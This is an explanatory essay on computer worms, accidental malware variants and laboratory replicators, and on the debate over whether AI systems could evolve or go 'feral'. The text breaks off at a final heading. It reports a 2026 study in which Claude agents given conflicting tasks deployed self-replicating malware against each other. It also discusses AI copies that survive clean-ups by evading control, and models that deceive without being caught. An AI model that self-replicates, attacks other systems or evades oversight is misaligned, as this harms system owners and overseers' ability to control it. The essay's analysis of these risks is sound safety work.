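# Computer worms, accidental malware variants, and whether software can start replicating unplanned

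## Self-copying programs and what it would mean for one to evolve

Computer viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves. They have spread across real machines since the early 1970s, at first as experiments and later mostly as malware, which is software written to do harm. As far as anyone has shown, every one of them goes back to a human programmer. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) put the number of new malicious programs in 2007 alone at more than 700,000. As far as they knew, people had engineered all the new viruses among them.

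Living things copy themselves too, and nobody wrote them. After some fifty years of self-copying software on networks, has any of it arisen, or got better at spreading, without an author? And does the answer tell us anything about language-model agents, meaning language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line or a browser? In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend the view that AI systems capable of evolving are a grave threat. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be dangerous, but thinks Müller and his colleagues overstate how close it is. Self-copying malware is the obvious record to check because it has run loose for decades. The conclusions we can draw from it depend a good deal on what we mean by "evolve" and "unplanned".

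### Replicators, viruses and worms

The broadest term is *replicator*, which the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced to generalise the idea of a gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives the definition he settled on: "anything in the universe of which copies are made". In this section, a replicator is anything with copies that can themselves be copied, such as a gene or a chain letter. This slightly stricter definition is more useful because there is no line of descent without copies of copies.

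"Self-copying program" is shorthand for a program that causes itself to be copied when a machine runs it. No replicator copies itself unaided. DNA, for example, needs a cell's molecular machinery. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford made the same point about computer viruses in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994). In his account, the computer that executes the code does the reproducing, much as somebody has to build a photocopier from its blueprint.

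A *virus* is a self-copying program that spreads by attaching itself to other programs or documents. An early example is Elk Cloner, which circulated among Apple II users on bulletin boards from 1981. Cohen (1987), who gave the term its technical meaning, described a program that infects others "by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself". So the definition left room for change from the start, although "evolved" there means no more than "altered". (Cohen's formal version is also very wide. Spafford complained that it takes in compilers, editors and ordinary file-transfer programs.)

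A *worm* is a self-copying program that runs on its own and spreads from machine to machine over a network. The standard example is the Internet worm of 2 November 1988. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* recounts how it broke into thousands of machines through flaws in their standard software. A *macro virus* is written in the scripting language of an office program and travels inside documents. The first to become widely known was Concept, which TechTarget's *macro virus* dates to 1995, when Microsoft accidentally shipped it to hundreds of corporations on a CD-ROM.

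### Three conditions for evolution

The most commonly cited account of what evolution by natural selection requires is probably that of the geneticist Richard Lewontin, according to *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007). *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) requires that individuals differ, that some survive and reproduce better than others, and that this success be correlated between parents and offspring. For programs, these conditions can be restated as replication, inherited variation, and differences in reproductive success. They don't refer to DNA or even life, and Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells, populations and whole ecosystems.

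A toy example shows how a self-copying program could evolve. A computer has room in memory for 1,000 programs and starts with 1,000 copies of one program. Every hour, each copy duplicates itself over a random slot. Occasionally a copying error deletes or changes an instruction. Most damaged copies do nothing, and working ones soon overwrite them. But one error happens to delete an unnecessary waiting step. The changed program duplicates itself every 50 minutes instead of every 60, and its copies also lack the waiting step.

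In five hours the fast type doubles six times and the slow type five times, so the ratio of fast to slow doubles every five hours. Starting from one fast program among 999 slow ones, the fast type fills half the memory after about 50 hours, provided its first few copies aren't overwritten by chance. This happens without anyone choosing the change or selecting the faster programs.

This process stops if any one of the conditions is missing. If copying never goes wrong, the memory holds 1,000 identical programs forever. If one program runs faster only because it is on a faster processor, its copies elsewhere don't inherit the advantage. If an error alters a greeting that the program prints on the screen, the change is heritable but doesn't affect the rate of copying, so its share of the memory rises and falls by chance.

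The toy example has a counterpart in chemistry. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which a single molecule of RNA, given raw materials and a copying enzyme, multiplies in a test tube with occasional mistakes. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the mutant gains on the original by a factor of about 1,400 in 41 minutes. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute and the mutation gave no advantage, so whether a variant is better depends on its environment. Lewontin notes that selection also occurs between two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, as long as one divides faster, so limited room isn't essential.

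### How much random change a program can take

Even when the conditions for evolution are met, how far it gets depends on what random changes do to the program. The *neutral share* of a program is the fraction of possible random changes that leave it working as before. Its *evolvability* is how readily random changes to it produce working, and sometimes better, programs.

Suppose a useful new feature needs four changes, and the first three are harmless but useless without the fourth. The chance that three random changes in a row all leave the program working is roughly the cube of the neutral share, which is about 1 in 37 for a neutral share of 30% and about 1 in 37 million for 0.3%. Iliopoulos and colleagues report a similar gap in tolerance of random change, with tens of percent for some languages built for evolution experiments and fractions of a percent for ordinary PC machine code, although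 they use a looser test that counts every changed program that can still reproduce at all. Evolution is still possible with a low neutral share as long as most copies are exact, because intact programs remain to try again from, but every multi-step improvement is enormously slower.

A high neutral share isn't enough to make a program evolvable. Adding a thousand filler instructions that never run would make nearly every random change harmless, but it would bring the program no closer to doing anything new. Small changes must also be able to lead to improvements, and that is much harder to measure than whether the program survives them.

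### Four things "unplanned" can mean

People who worry about software replicating unplanned may have any of four quite different events in mind.

The most ordinary case is a replicator that somebody designed and that behaves in ways its author did not intend, without any change to the program. Some early viruses infected the same file repeatedly, and the growing file used up memory and made the virus easier to notice. Spafford blamed most of the damage from viruses on bugs and unforeseen interactions of this kind. The accidental distribution of the Concept virus on a Microsoft CD-ROM also belongs here, although the virus itself worked as written.

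An *accidental viable variant* is a copy that has been altered by an error but can still replicate generation after generation. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a case in the CIH family of Windows viruses, where random corruption hit a nonessential stretch of code. The virus still replicated, and most scanners no longer recognised it. They also mention macro viruses, which a fault in Microsoft Word corrupted into thousands of variants. Not every new variant is viable. Spafford knew of two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined to form infections unlike either parent, but the offspring usually could not replicate further.

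*Cumulative adaptation* requires several useful inherited changes that build on one another under selection. A corruption that happens to get a program past a scanner is only one step. The best-known demonstration of the whole process is Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Ray stocked it with a hand-written self-copying program of 80 instructions and left it to run with random errors. Parasites appeared that used other programs' code to reproduce, followed by programs immune to the parasites, and then by parasites that got around the immunity. In other runs, the copying algorithm became 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours.

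So self-copying programs can evolve, at least in a language that suits them. Ray designed Tierra's instruction set to make evolution possible, believing that ordinary machine code is "brittle" and that almost any random change breaks it. For this reason, Ray expected real viruses and worms to go on replicating without evolving. Even so, Ray's most urgent argument for keeping such experiments inside a simulated machine was the risk of evolving programs that would be hard to eradicate. That caution seems right for a barrier that people believe in but haven't tested very hard.

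The most radical event is *spontaneous origin*, in which a replicator that nobody wrote arises where none existed before. This too has happened in the laboratory. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes, each treated as a program in a tiny language. The system repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result, and split it again. Because programs in this language can overwrite themselves and their neighbour, the strings changed as they ran. In 40% of 1,000 runs, stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and came to dominate the soup.

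The team mainly credited self-modification, in which programs rewrite themselves and each other. A later paper from an overlapping group at Google corrects this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that spots a self-copying program when it first appears, well before it takes over. The soup of interacting programs needed on average about 5 million tested programs to produce one. Drawing strings at random needed 29 million, only about six times as many. Weighting the random draw toward bytes that are instructions in the language reduced this to 450,000, and one further adjustment reduced it to 94,000. Interaction is therefore not especially effective at creating replicators in this system, though a replicator still needs it to spread.

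These figures mostly reflect how short a self-copying program can be in that language. One chance in 29 million is slightly worse than the chance of guessing three particular bytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a minimal language called SUBLEQ, in which the shortest handwritten replicators are much longer, and saw none arise. By Spafford's figures, real viruses of the early 1990s were typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long. If only twenty of those bytes had to be exactly right, blind sampling would take around 10<sup>48</sup> attempts. This comparison is crude, because the software on a real computer is far from random and much of it already copies files. Still, it gives some idea of why a result from a soup of 64-byte strings doesn't carry over to the internet.

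Once replicators exist in such a soup, they can also adapt. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs that solved small algebra problems got to interact more often, and lineages that both copied themselves and solved the problems came to dominate. The programs again started out random, and the experimenters supplied no copying routine.

Unintended behaviour is common in the malware record, and a few accidental variants are well documented, but these demonstrations of cumulative adaptation and spontaneous origin come from laboratory systems built for the purpose. The sections below treat these four phenomena separately because the evidence for each is so different.

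### Unplanned and undesigned

The distinction between *unplanned* and *undesigned* events also matters, mainly because of AI agents. An event is unplanned if no person intended it, and undesigned if no person or AI system worked it out. For most of the history of malware, people were the only designers, so a program that no person had planned was nearly always one that nobody had designed.

In a more recent case, self-replicating malware was unplanned but still designed. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study of how AI agents interact. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the researchers started three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and set each to move a shared codebase into a different programming language. With their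 tasks in conflict, the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The malware was unplanned because the assignment was to translate code, but it was designed because the agents produced it while pursuing their tasks, not through random error.

The parasites in Tierra are the reverse case: Ray set out to get evolution and got it, but nobody designed the parasites.

Brittleness and a low share of neutral mutations hinder undesigned change, but they are weak evidence about a system that can read a program, understand what it does and rewrite it so that it still runs. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its announcement of the work that Boudry criticised, says a central difference between evolving AI and organisms is that such AI could improve its function by design and pass the improvements on, without waiting for a useful mutation.

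## Two readings of the malware record

Spafford (1994) and Iliopoulos and colleagues (Virus Bulletin conference, 2008) agreed that no computer virus had yet evolved the way living things do, but they disagreed about why.

Spafford thinks that changes to viruses come from programmers, and that making a virus that could evolve would be an enormous feat of programming. If we extend this to self-copying software in general, we get the *engineering reading* of the record, the view that replication on real machines has to be engineered, both to start and to improve. Iliopoulos and colleagues blame machine code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, because a random change to it usually breaks the program. This is the *medium reading*, where "medium" means a program's language and the machine that runs it.

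If the engineering reading is right, decades of malware are evidence about self-copying software of any kind. If the medium reading is right, they are mainly evidence about machine code, and a replicator in a language that tolerates errors better could behave quite differently.

### Programmers as the only source of change

Spafford compared computer viruses with Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin's list of nine properties of life. Viruses do well on several of them. A virus carries a description of itself and interacts with its surroundings, and the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. Viruses do badly on metabolism, because the computer uses about the same energy whether it is running a virus, a game or nothing. They also fail on the ability to evolve.

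Spafford used "evolve" to mean a change in function or attributes. This rules out polymorphic viruses, which change their appearance with each copy, because they still do the same things and a person devised the pattern of alteration. Known viruses also had many variants, over a dozen in some cases, which the definition doesn't exclude. Some variants differed by only two or three instructions, and others in how they activated and replicated. Spafford attributed them to programmers who had altered a virus to get past antivirus software or to do a different kind of damage.

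He also attributed strikingly lifelike behaviour to programmers. The DenZuk virus, for example, sought out and overwrote copies of another virus, Brain, as a predator might, because a programmer had written it that way. Living things mutate randomly from causes such as background radiation, whereas "programmers are the only source of change to computer viruses".

Spafford thought that somebody could conceivably program an evolving virus, but that it would be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. He doubted that it could run on enough machines to evolve. He gave no calculation for the size.

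Some of the best support for the engineering reading comes from people on the other side. Iliopoulos and colleagues attributed all the new viruses of 2007, as far as they knew, to human engineering. One of the three, Péter Ször, worked at the security company Symantec, and a counterexample would have helped their own argument. Still, so many new programs appeared that year that they can hardly have traced each one to its author.

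### Why the absence is informative

The absence of an event is informative only if the event had a fair chance of happening. The engineering reading meets this condition reasonably well. In the seven years after Brain appeared in January 1986, the number of known viruses grew to several thousand, and Spafford estimated that several hundred were well established on machines around the world. Antivirus software removed the ones it recognised, so there was selection too. Iliopoulos and colleagues also say that replication and selection are naturally present in malware.

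That leaves variation as the missing ingredient, for one of two reasons. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so errors may have been too rare, or errors may have been common enough but nearly always fatal. Neither explanation implies that replicators in general need an engineer. Supporting that stronger claim would require a replicator that had plenty of survivable variation and still failed to adapt, and ordinary viruses lacked such variation.

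Spafford wrote that the source of the variants "appears to be programmers", which is probably right for a virus with a new message or trigger. But a small corruption could also produce a difference of two or three instructions. The accidental variants that Iliopoulos and colleagues describe show that "only source" is too strong as a general rule, even if programmers account for nearly all variants.

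*Viruses Are Good for You*, a popular article of the time, called computer viruses "products not of nature but of culture". According to a passage from it in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, viruses in the wild had never been known to evolve, but viruses and antivirus programs had been driving each other to greater sophistication, much as predators and prey do. Selection was therefore already shaping malware, with people supplying the variation. The record specifically lacks improvement from variation that nobody designed.

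### Changing appearance and changing behaviour

Iliopoulos and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of variation. *Cryptic variation* changes what a program looks like but not what it does, while *functional variation* changes what it does. Malware had become very good at cryptic variation. Polymorphic and metamorphic viruses could produce endless copies that looked different but all kept the same core behaviour.

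Suppose a virus has made 1,000 copies that all look different but alter the same system file. A scanner that searches for a fixed pattern of bytes may miss most of them, but a monitor that blocks any program from altering that file stops all 1,000. Now suppose ten of the copies have an inherited change that lets them spread without touching the file. Those ten survive and reproduce. Iliopoulos and colleagues conclude that without functional variation there are no differences in reproductive success, and therefore no evolution.

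This is a bit too strong, as one of their own examples shows. The corruption that hid the CIH virus from most scanners looks like cryptic variation by their definition, yet it gave the altered copy an advantage that its descendants could inherit. A change matters to selection when it affects survival in a particular environment, and a virus's appearance affects its survival where pattern scanners are common.

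The distinction is still useful, though more narrowly, because a program that only changes its appearance can get better at hiding from scanners that look for patterns but can't acquire a new way of spreading.

### Working functions as building blocks

Iliopoulos and colleagues reject random mutation as a source of functional variation in machine code, because too few mutations are neutral for a lineage to reach the rare useful ones through harmless changes. Malware could instead be written in a new language that tolerates mutation better, but they call the prospects for such a design "daunting".

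They proposed instead that malware could vary by adding whole functions. An operating system already contains many working functions that any program can call. Their hypothetical malware is a set of functions, including an "evolutionary function" that occasionally adds a working function from the surroundings to a new copy. Bacteria do something similar when they exchange short pieces of DNA called plasmids. Because each borrowed function already works, adding it is much less likely to break the program than altering instructions at random. Security software then selects among the variants. They said that, given enough harmless variation and enough opportunities in the environment, complex adaptive behaviour becomes "an expected result rather than an improbability".

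Their proposal is a plausibility argument, although they called it a theoretical proof. They built nothing, and they said only that a borrowed function would help "very rarely", without estimating how often. The frequency matters a lot because a function can run without crashing and still be filler, unconnected to the rest of the program. So the proposal gives a good reason to expect a higher neutral share, but a much weaker reason to expect evolvability.

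A person would also have to write the evolutionary function, so if the scheme worked, the undesigned adaptations would come from a capacity that someone had designed. Iliopoulos and colleagues were less alarmed than their main argument might suggest, because they thought it entirely possible that evolution would mostly lead to harmless forms, as often happens with biological diseases.

### Earlier versions of the medium reading

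The idea that the medium matters is older than their paper. Cohen (1987) argued in *Computer Viruses* that data and programs are not fundamentally distinct, because information only has meaning in its interpretation. The same string of symbols can be inert on one system and infectious on another. In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he described viruses as "really only part of a pair", the other part being the environment. If so, whether a replicator can evolve depends on both the replicator and its environment, and the malware record covers only the combinations that people have tried.

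Spafford used the same dependence on the computer to argue that viruses are *not* alive. I think both uses are legitimate, because Spafford was asking what to call a virus and Cohen was asking what it depends on.

Paul-Michael Agapow raised the possibility of virus evolution in a 1993 paper, *Computer viruses: The inevitability of evolution?* In *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses* (1996), he looked for similarities between the code sequences of working programs and concluded that programs are "far less brittle than expected". He still thought a virus was unlikely to arise from nothing, but considered the evolution of existing viruses feasible.

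Iliopoulos and colleagues can't easily rely on Agapow for support, because they explain the absence of evolving malware by saying that machine code is too brittle. If it isn't, they need another explanation, and the engineering reading looks better. However, finding similar sequences in two working programs is weaker evidence than mutating a program and seeing whether it runs. Such similarity suggests that working programs lie fairly close together, but not that every step between them also works.

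### Weeks instead of geological ages

Iliopoulos and colleagues respond to the objection that malware lacks the vast populations and geological time that evolution needs. They argue that time should be measured in generations, and computer viruses can reproduce many orders of magnitude faster than bacteria. They also expected mutation rates to be higher and selection to be stronger.

They add that even organisms sometimes adapt quickly. Lizards developed new gut structures during a 36-year experiment. In a laboratory experiment, one strain of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate through several mutations over about 31,500 generations. They estimate that malware could go through a similar number of generations within weeks.

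That works out at about one generation a minute for three weeks, which is easy enough for a program copying itself within one machine. But the selection they have in mind comes from defences on many different machines, and a virus that needs a day to reach its next host would take 86 years to get through 31,500 generations. A fast worm would be much quicker, until it ran out of vulnerable machines. So the reply refutes the claim that evolution *always* needs geological time, but the estimate of weeks depends on a shorter generation time than much real malware would have.

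Their other example has a different weakness. Digital organisms in a research system evolved complex functions from simpler ones within days, but the same paper points out that the environments in such systems reward specific behaviours. Nobody has set up the internet to reward the intermediate steps towards a new way of spreading, though some of those steps might happen to be useful anyway.

### Why virus writers did not build one

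If evolving malware is as feasible as the medium reading suggests, it seems odd that decades of ingenious and often malicious programmers did not produce it. Motive is probably part of the explanation. A 2005 Virus Bulletin article on the Bagle worm describes authors who wanted a large network of infected machines and a good list of email addresses, and no longer cared about seeing their creations on the news. A program that changes unpredictably and often breaks is a poor tool for that purpose, especially when new variants are easy to write by hand.

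Another part of the answer is that some people did try. In the same issue, Peter Ferrie and Heather Shannon analysed Zellome, a worm that contained a genetic algorithm, a procedure that mutates and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best. The algorithm evolved only a formula for unscrambling the worm's own body, and it scored each formula by how close it came to the required output, regardless of whether the worm survived. The search took between five minutes and half a day, and Virus Bulletin's analysts found the result essentially no different from that of a standard polymorphic engine.

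Thomas Sperl's work is more relevant. He set out to build the tolerant language that Iliopoulos and colleagues had found daunting. *Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2011) describes a program that ran on an ordinary Windows computer and copied itself within a single directory. A small translator turned the program's one-byte instruction codes into machine code. There were 256 possible codes for only 49 instructions, so several codes could stand for the same instruction, much as several DNA triplets can stand for the same amino acid. Each new copy had a 68% to 90% chance of at least one random change.

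Sperl stopped the first long run after some hundred generations and found that all the files were identical. A mutation had disabled the instruction that carried out mutation. Copies with this change no longer produced broken offspring, so they spread faster and replaced the others.

Suppose every program makes five copies, and mutation ruins two of them. A lineage that has stopped mutating keeps all five, so over ten generations it grows about 165 times as much as the others. The evolutionary function that Iliopoulos and colleagues propose could have the same problem. If its additions do more harm than good on average, copies that lose the function will do better in the short run, unless the defences change so fast that constant novelty is an advantage.

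Sperl then added a separate program that hunted down clones. After an estimated 400 to 600 further generations, the survivors differed from their ancestor in about 192 places. Many of these changes were in unused parts of the file. One change did affect behaviour, but only by allowing three extra characters in the names of new files. Sperl noted that natural selection was nearly absent from the experiment and listed the development of new functions as the most important open question.

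The experiment does count against one of Spafford's arguments. Sperl's whole program, which copied itself and had a tolerant language and built-in mutation, took up about 6 kilobytes. That is not much more than the largest of the typical viruses Spafford had described, and much smaller than an operating system. Spafford could fairly answer that the program hadn't evolved anything very impressive.

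Flibi, a virus of this general kind, soon followed. Ferrie (2011), in *Flibi night*, reported that it also translated redundant codes into machine instructions and made random changes to its copies. Unlike Zellome, it could in principle acquire new behaviour, because a mutation might make it call a different system function. But its mutations were often lethal, and Ferrie expected random deletions to reduce it to the minimum needed for copying. He also thought that good generic detection could wipe it out before it changed beyond recognition. Sperl (2011), in *Imitation of Life*, then added insertions, deletions and the transfer of code between programs, and Ferrie (2011), in *Flibi*, reported a new version of the virus that could transfer code in this way.

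The medium reading explains reasonably well why nobody built such a thing for so long, but that explanation partly supports the other reading. If malware can evolve only when somebody writes a special language and keeps mutation switched on, then evolution on ordinary machines does have to be engineered. The two readings lead to different expectations only where a forgiving medium already exists for some other reason, such as a scripting language that continues after errors or an AI agent that can act on imperfect instructions.

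The medium reading could also become impossible to refute if its defenders blame the medium for every failure. They should accept that if a large, long-lived population of replicators in a tolerant language failed to adapt under real selection, that would be strong evidence against it. Neither Sperl's experiment nor Flibi comes close to meeting those conditions.

The disagreement comes down to a handful of factual questions:

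| Question | Expected on the engineering reading | Expected on the medium reading |
|---|---|---|
| Did accidentally altered malware keep replicating and gain further useful changes? | Altered copies die out or gain nothing more | Useful changes build up where the language forgives errors |
| How much random change does ordinary program code survive? | Perhaps a fair amount, and it still did not evolve | Very little |
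| When researchers breed malware, do new functions appear? | Only what the researchers built in | Yes, given tolerant building blocks |
| How many real chances to evolve did fifty years of malware have? | A great many | Few, because copying was exact or errors were fatal |
| Can replicators adapt in a forgiving medium that nobody built for evolution? | No | Yes, given enough copies and selection |

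## The argument that AI systems could start to evolve

Ordinary malware replicated and underwent selection, but it had hardly any inherited variation that didn't break it. AI systems might supply that variation, because a language model can read a program and rewrite it so that it still runs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the fullest version of this argument in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026). They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think current trends may soon produce such systems.

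HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that evolving AI systems could be dangerous well before they match human intelligence. It gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but manipulates the mammals it infects.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls it.

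A company that wants a better customer-service agent could breed one by writing 100 variants of the agent's instructions, scoring them on old conversations, keeping the best five and making new variants of those. A variant that happened to be good at copying itself to other machines would have no advantage, because the company does all the copying. If the agents could instead rent servers and start copies of themselves, they would form an ecosystem. The ones that brought in enough money to rent more servers would become common, whether or not the customers were happy.

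Breeding is already routine in AI development, where engineers repeatedly vary and select prompts and whole models. Müller and his colleagues cite Tierra as an example of an ecosystem, because nobody scored its programs. They think some current techniques are "edging closer" to one, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the new version on benchmarks. The agents improve at coding, which also makes them better at improving agents.

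The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (the long version of Boudry's July 2026 letter to PNAS) that people chose the benchmarks, which test how well an agent fixes software bugs and solves coding problems. Whether an agent has offspring depends largely on its score, and none of the agents reproduces on its own outside the experiment. Boudry seems right that this is breeding. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine produces many variants that work, which ordinary malware never did.

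### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

An AI agent's copies can inherit what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles built up at the forge. If an agent spends a day finding a way around a faulty payment service and saves a note about it, every copy made with its notes starts out with the solution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. They also endorse a proposal by Müller and his colleagues to treat fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model) as genetic material.

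Recombining ready-made parts can also speed up evolution. If a lineage takes about 1,000 generations to find each of four useful features, and has to find them one after another, it needs around 4,000 generations to collect all four. If it can copy features from other lineages, it only needs each feature to exist somewhere already. Bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance this way. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his colleagues argue that a language model could go further by predicting what it needs to replicate and survive, then finding code that provides it.

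The malware that Iliopoulos and colleagues imagined would have borrowed functions blindly. A model that understands what a function does could choose far better.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that developers' free sharing of improvements and redesign of systems in large leaps count against calling the process Darwinian. In textbook natural selection, small random changes accumulate along separate lines of descent. When developers share and redesign in these ways, the lines mix and natural selection "loses traction". But this mostly concerns how a useful trait arises. If nobody controls which systems get copied, selection can still determine which traits spread, and Boudry and Friederich themselves consider the guidance of selection more important than the source of variation.

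### Why imperfect control can backfire

Müller and his colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving system will select for the ability to escape control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria and pesticides select for resistant pests.

Suppose a self-replicating agent has a million copies, and 1 in 10,000 has an inherited trait that helps it hide. A clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. That leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones, so the hidden type has gone from 0.01% of the population to nearly 5%. If the survivors grow back to a million in the same proportions, a second identical clean-up leaves about 24,000 hidden copies and fewer than 1,000 ordinary ones, over twenty times as many survivors in total as the first.

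The result depends on the hidden type already existing and on the survivors having time to recover. Defenders could improve their chances by using two unrelated methods at once, since a copy would then need two rare traits to survive. So imperfect control doesn't always backfire, though it becomes less effective with repetition. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a much stricter recommendation, that human control over the reproduction of AI systems be centralised, "absolute and complete". Models that anyone can download, copy and modify already fail to meet that standard.

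### Domesticated and feral AI

The worry that selection could turn AI against people is older than the PNAS article and originally concerned competition between companies and between militaries rather than escaped agents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems differ, developers copy the more successful designs, and some designs therefore spread more than others, which meets Lewontin's three conditions. Hendrycks gave the example of an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law". It has more options than an agent that must never break the law, so it will generally do better, and competitors will adopt it. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, Hendrycks concluded that the most influential AI agents would probably be selfish, even if some developers built altruistic ones.

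Boudry and Friederich think the meaning of "natural selection" changes halfway through this argument. Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and dog breeding also meets them. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and breeders decide which ones reproduce. Yet breeders made most dogs docile by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Selection reliably produces selfishness when it is *blind*, meaning that no intelligent agent does the choosing. Hendrycks has shown only that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions.

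Their test for domestication is control over reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. An animal that regains control of its own reproduction has "gone feral", and an AI system would go feral if it began copying itself without human supervision. Even then, it would evolve only if there were also a source of variation. Domesticated AI systems can still be very dangerous, for example if an army selects them for how well they kill.

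Competition does not always undermine domestication. Boudry and Friederich point out that it made flying much safer, because passengers wanted safety and airlines with poor records lost business. But competition has this effect when the harm is easy to see and falls on the customer. The lawbreaking agent in Hendrycks's example benefits its owner and harms someone else, so the owner has little reason to get rid of it. Boudry and Friederich can fairly attribute this to human selfishness rather than a drive in the machine, but then their objection is mainly to Hendrycks's explanation, and the agent is just as harmful.

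### Many breeders and imperfect tests

Müller and his colleagues think that the comparison with domestication assumes too much central control, and that ecology is a closer comparison. Users, hobbyists and competitors can modify a freely available model. Even if the original developer selects for docility, others may select for virality, evading filters or attacking computers.

Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the historical varieties of crops and dogs, often without any conscious plan. Having many different selectors may even make AI systems less likely to all converge on one dangerous type. This is a good answer as long as people do the copying. It doesn't cover someone breeding an AI system for its ability to spread, because that trait could later make selection by people unnecessary.

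A further objection is that AI developers will select for cognitive capacity, which may well affect control, whereas fur colour and milk yield don't affect whether a farmer can control an animal. Boudry points to chess computers, which have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a weak test because they only choose moves. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has a narrow goal and no conception of how it interacts with the world. Agents that get better at using computers, by contrast, also acquire skills that would help them spread.

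In their July 2026 reply to the letter, Müller and colleagues add that tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that they can examine only its behaviour, and that such tests will struggle to find rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching it, and a billion tasks in everyday use would produce about 1,000 failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the premise but notes that breeders worked without any knowledge of genetics for millennia. Breeders did have accidents, though, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. None of this implies that the failures would be selfish, but the objection from Müller and colleagues doesn't depend on that.

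Boudry's treatment of deception is less convincing. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* says that deceptive behaviour lowers a model's fitness, because AI companies retrain their models and select against it. *What Does AI Want?* says that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives. But if companies discard the models they catch deceiving, a model that deceives without being caught has an advantage, like the hidden copies in the clean-up example. In response to a similar worry, Boudry and Friederich say that a Darwinian build-up would take many generations, and that designers would have to miss it or fail to counteract it at every stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. Their reply remains the best reason to doubt this route to selfish AI, but its strength depends on how good the designers' tests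 are.

### Computer viruses as the closest analogue

Boudry agrees that feral AIs would probably be very hard to stamp out, since every attempt would favour the ones that evade it. But he doesn't expect them to end the world, and one of his main reasons is the history of malware. He calls computer viruses "the closest analogue to feral AIs". A new virus gets a temporary advantage, but defenders catch up long before it has infected every computer. This has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Boudry expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the feral ones in the same way.

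This analogy is flawed because the viruses did not evolve by themselves. They reproduced without supervision, but people improved them. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they have no source of mutation or recombination. In *The Selfish Machine*, which summarizes that paper, Boudry (2025) adds that viruses have an intelligent designer. The essay also mentions viruses that mutate their own code to stay ahead of antivirus software, but these are the polymorphic and metamorphic kinds, which vary only in appearance.

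The arms race over computer viruses was between the people who wrote them and the people who defended against them. Once defenders had blocked a virus, it generally stayed blocked until somebody wrote a new version, and if its author lost interest, it stopped improving. A population of feral AIs that could adapt would keep producing new versions without anyone working on them. The malware record contains no example of defenders facing a threat of this kind.

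The record of computer viruses and worms is still somewhat reassuring about feral AIs that change only through blind error, because defenders coped with virus writers, who could think ahead and so were tougher opponents than random mutation. It is much less reassuring about AIs that can work out their own improvements, which would combine a programmer's foresight with a worm's ability to spread. Defenders would have AI too, so it isn't obvious who would come out ahead. Boudry and Friederich would not call this blind evolution, because intelligent AIs outside human control might direct their own development. Such self-direction weakens the case for expecting selfishness to evolve, but it doesn't make the AIs any easier to remove.

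Another difference is in Boudry's favour. Malware authors generally write their programs to do harm, whereas a feral AI might start with training that made it helpful. A commenter on the essay observed that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them and are more likely to lick people than bite them. It is unknown how long an AI's helpful traits would last under selection for spreading.

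### How near it is

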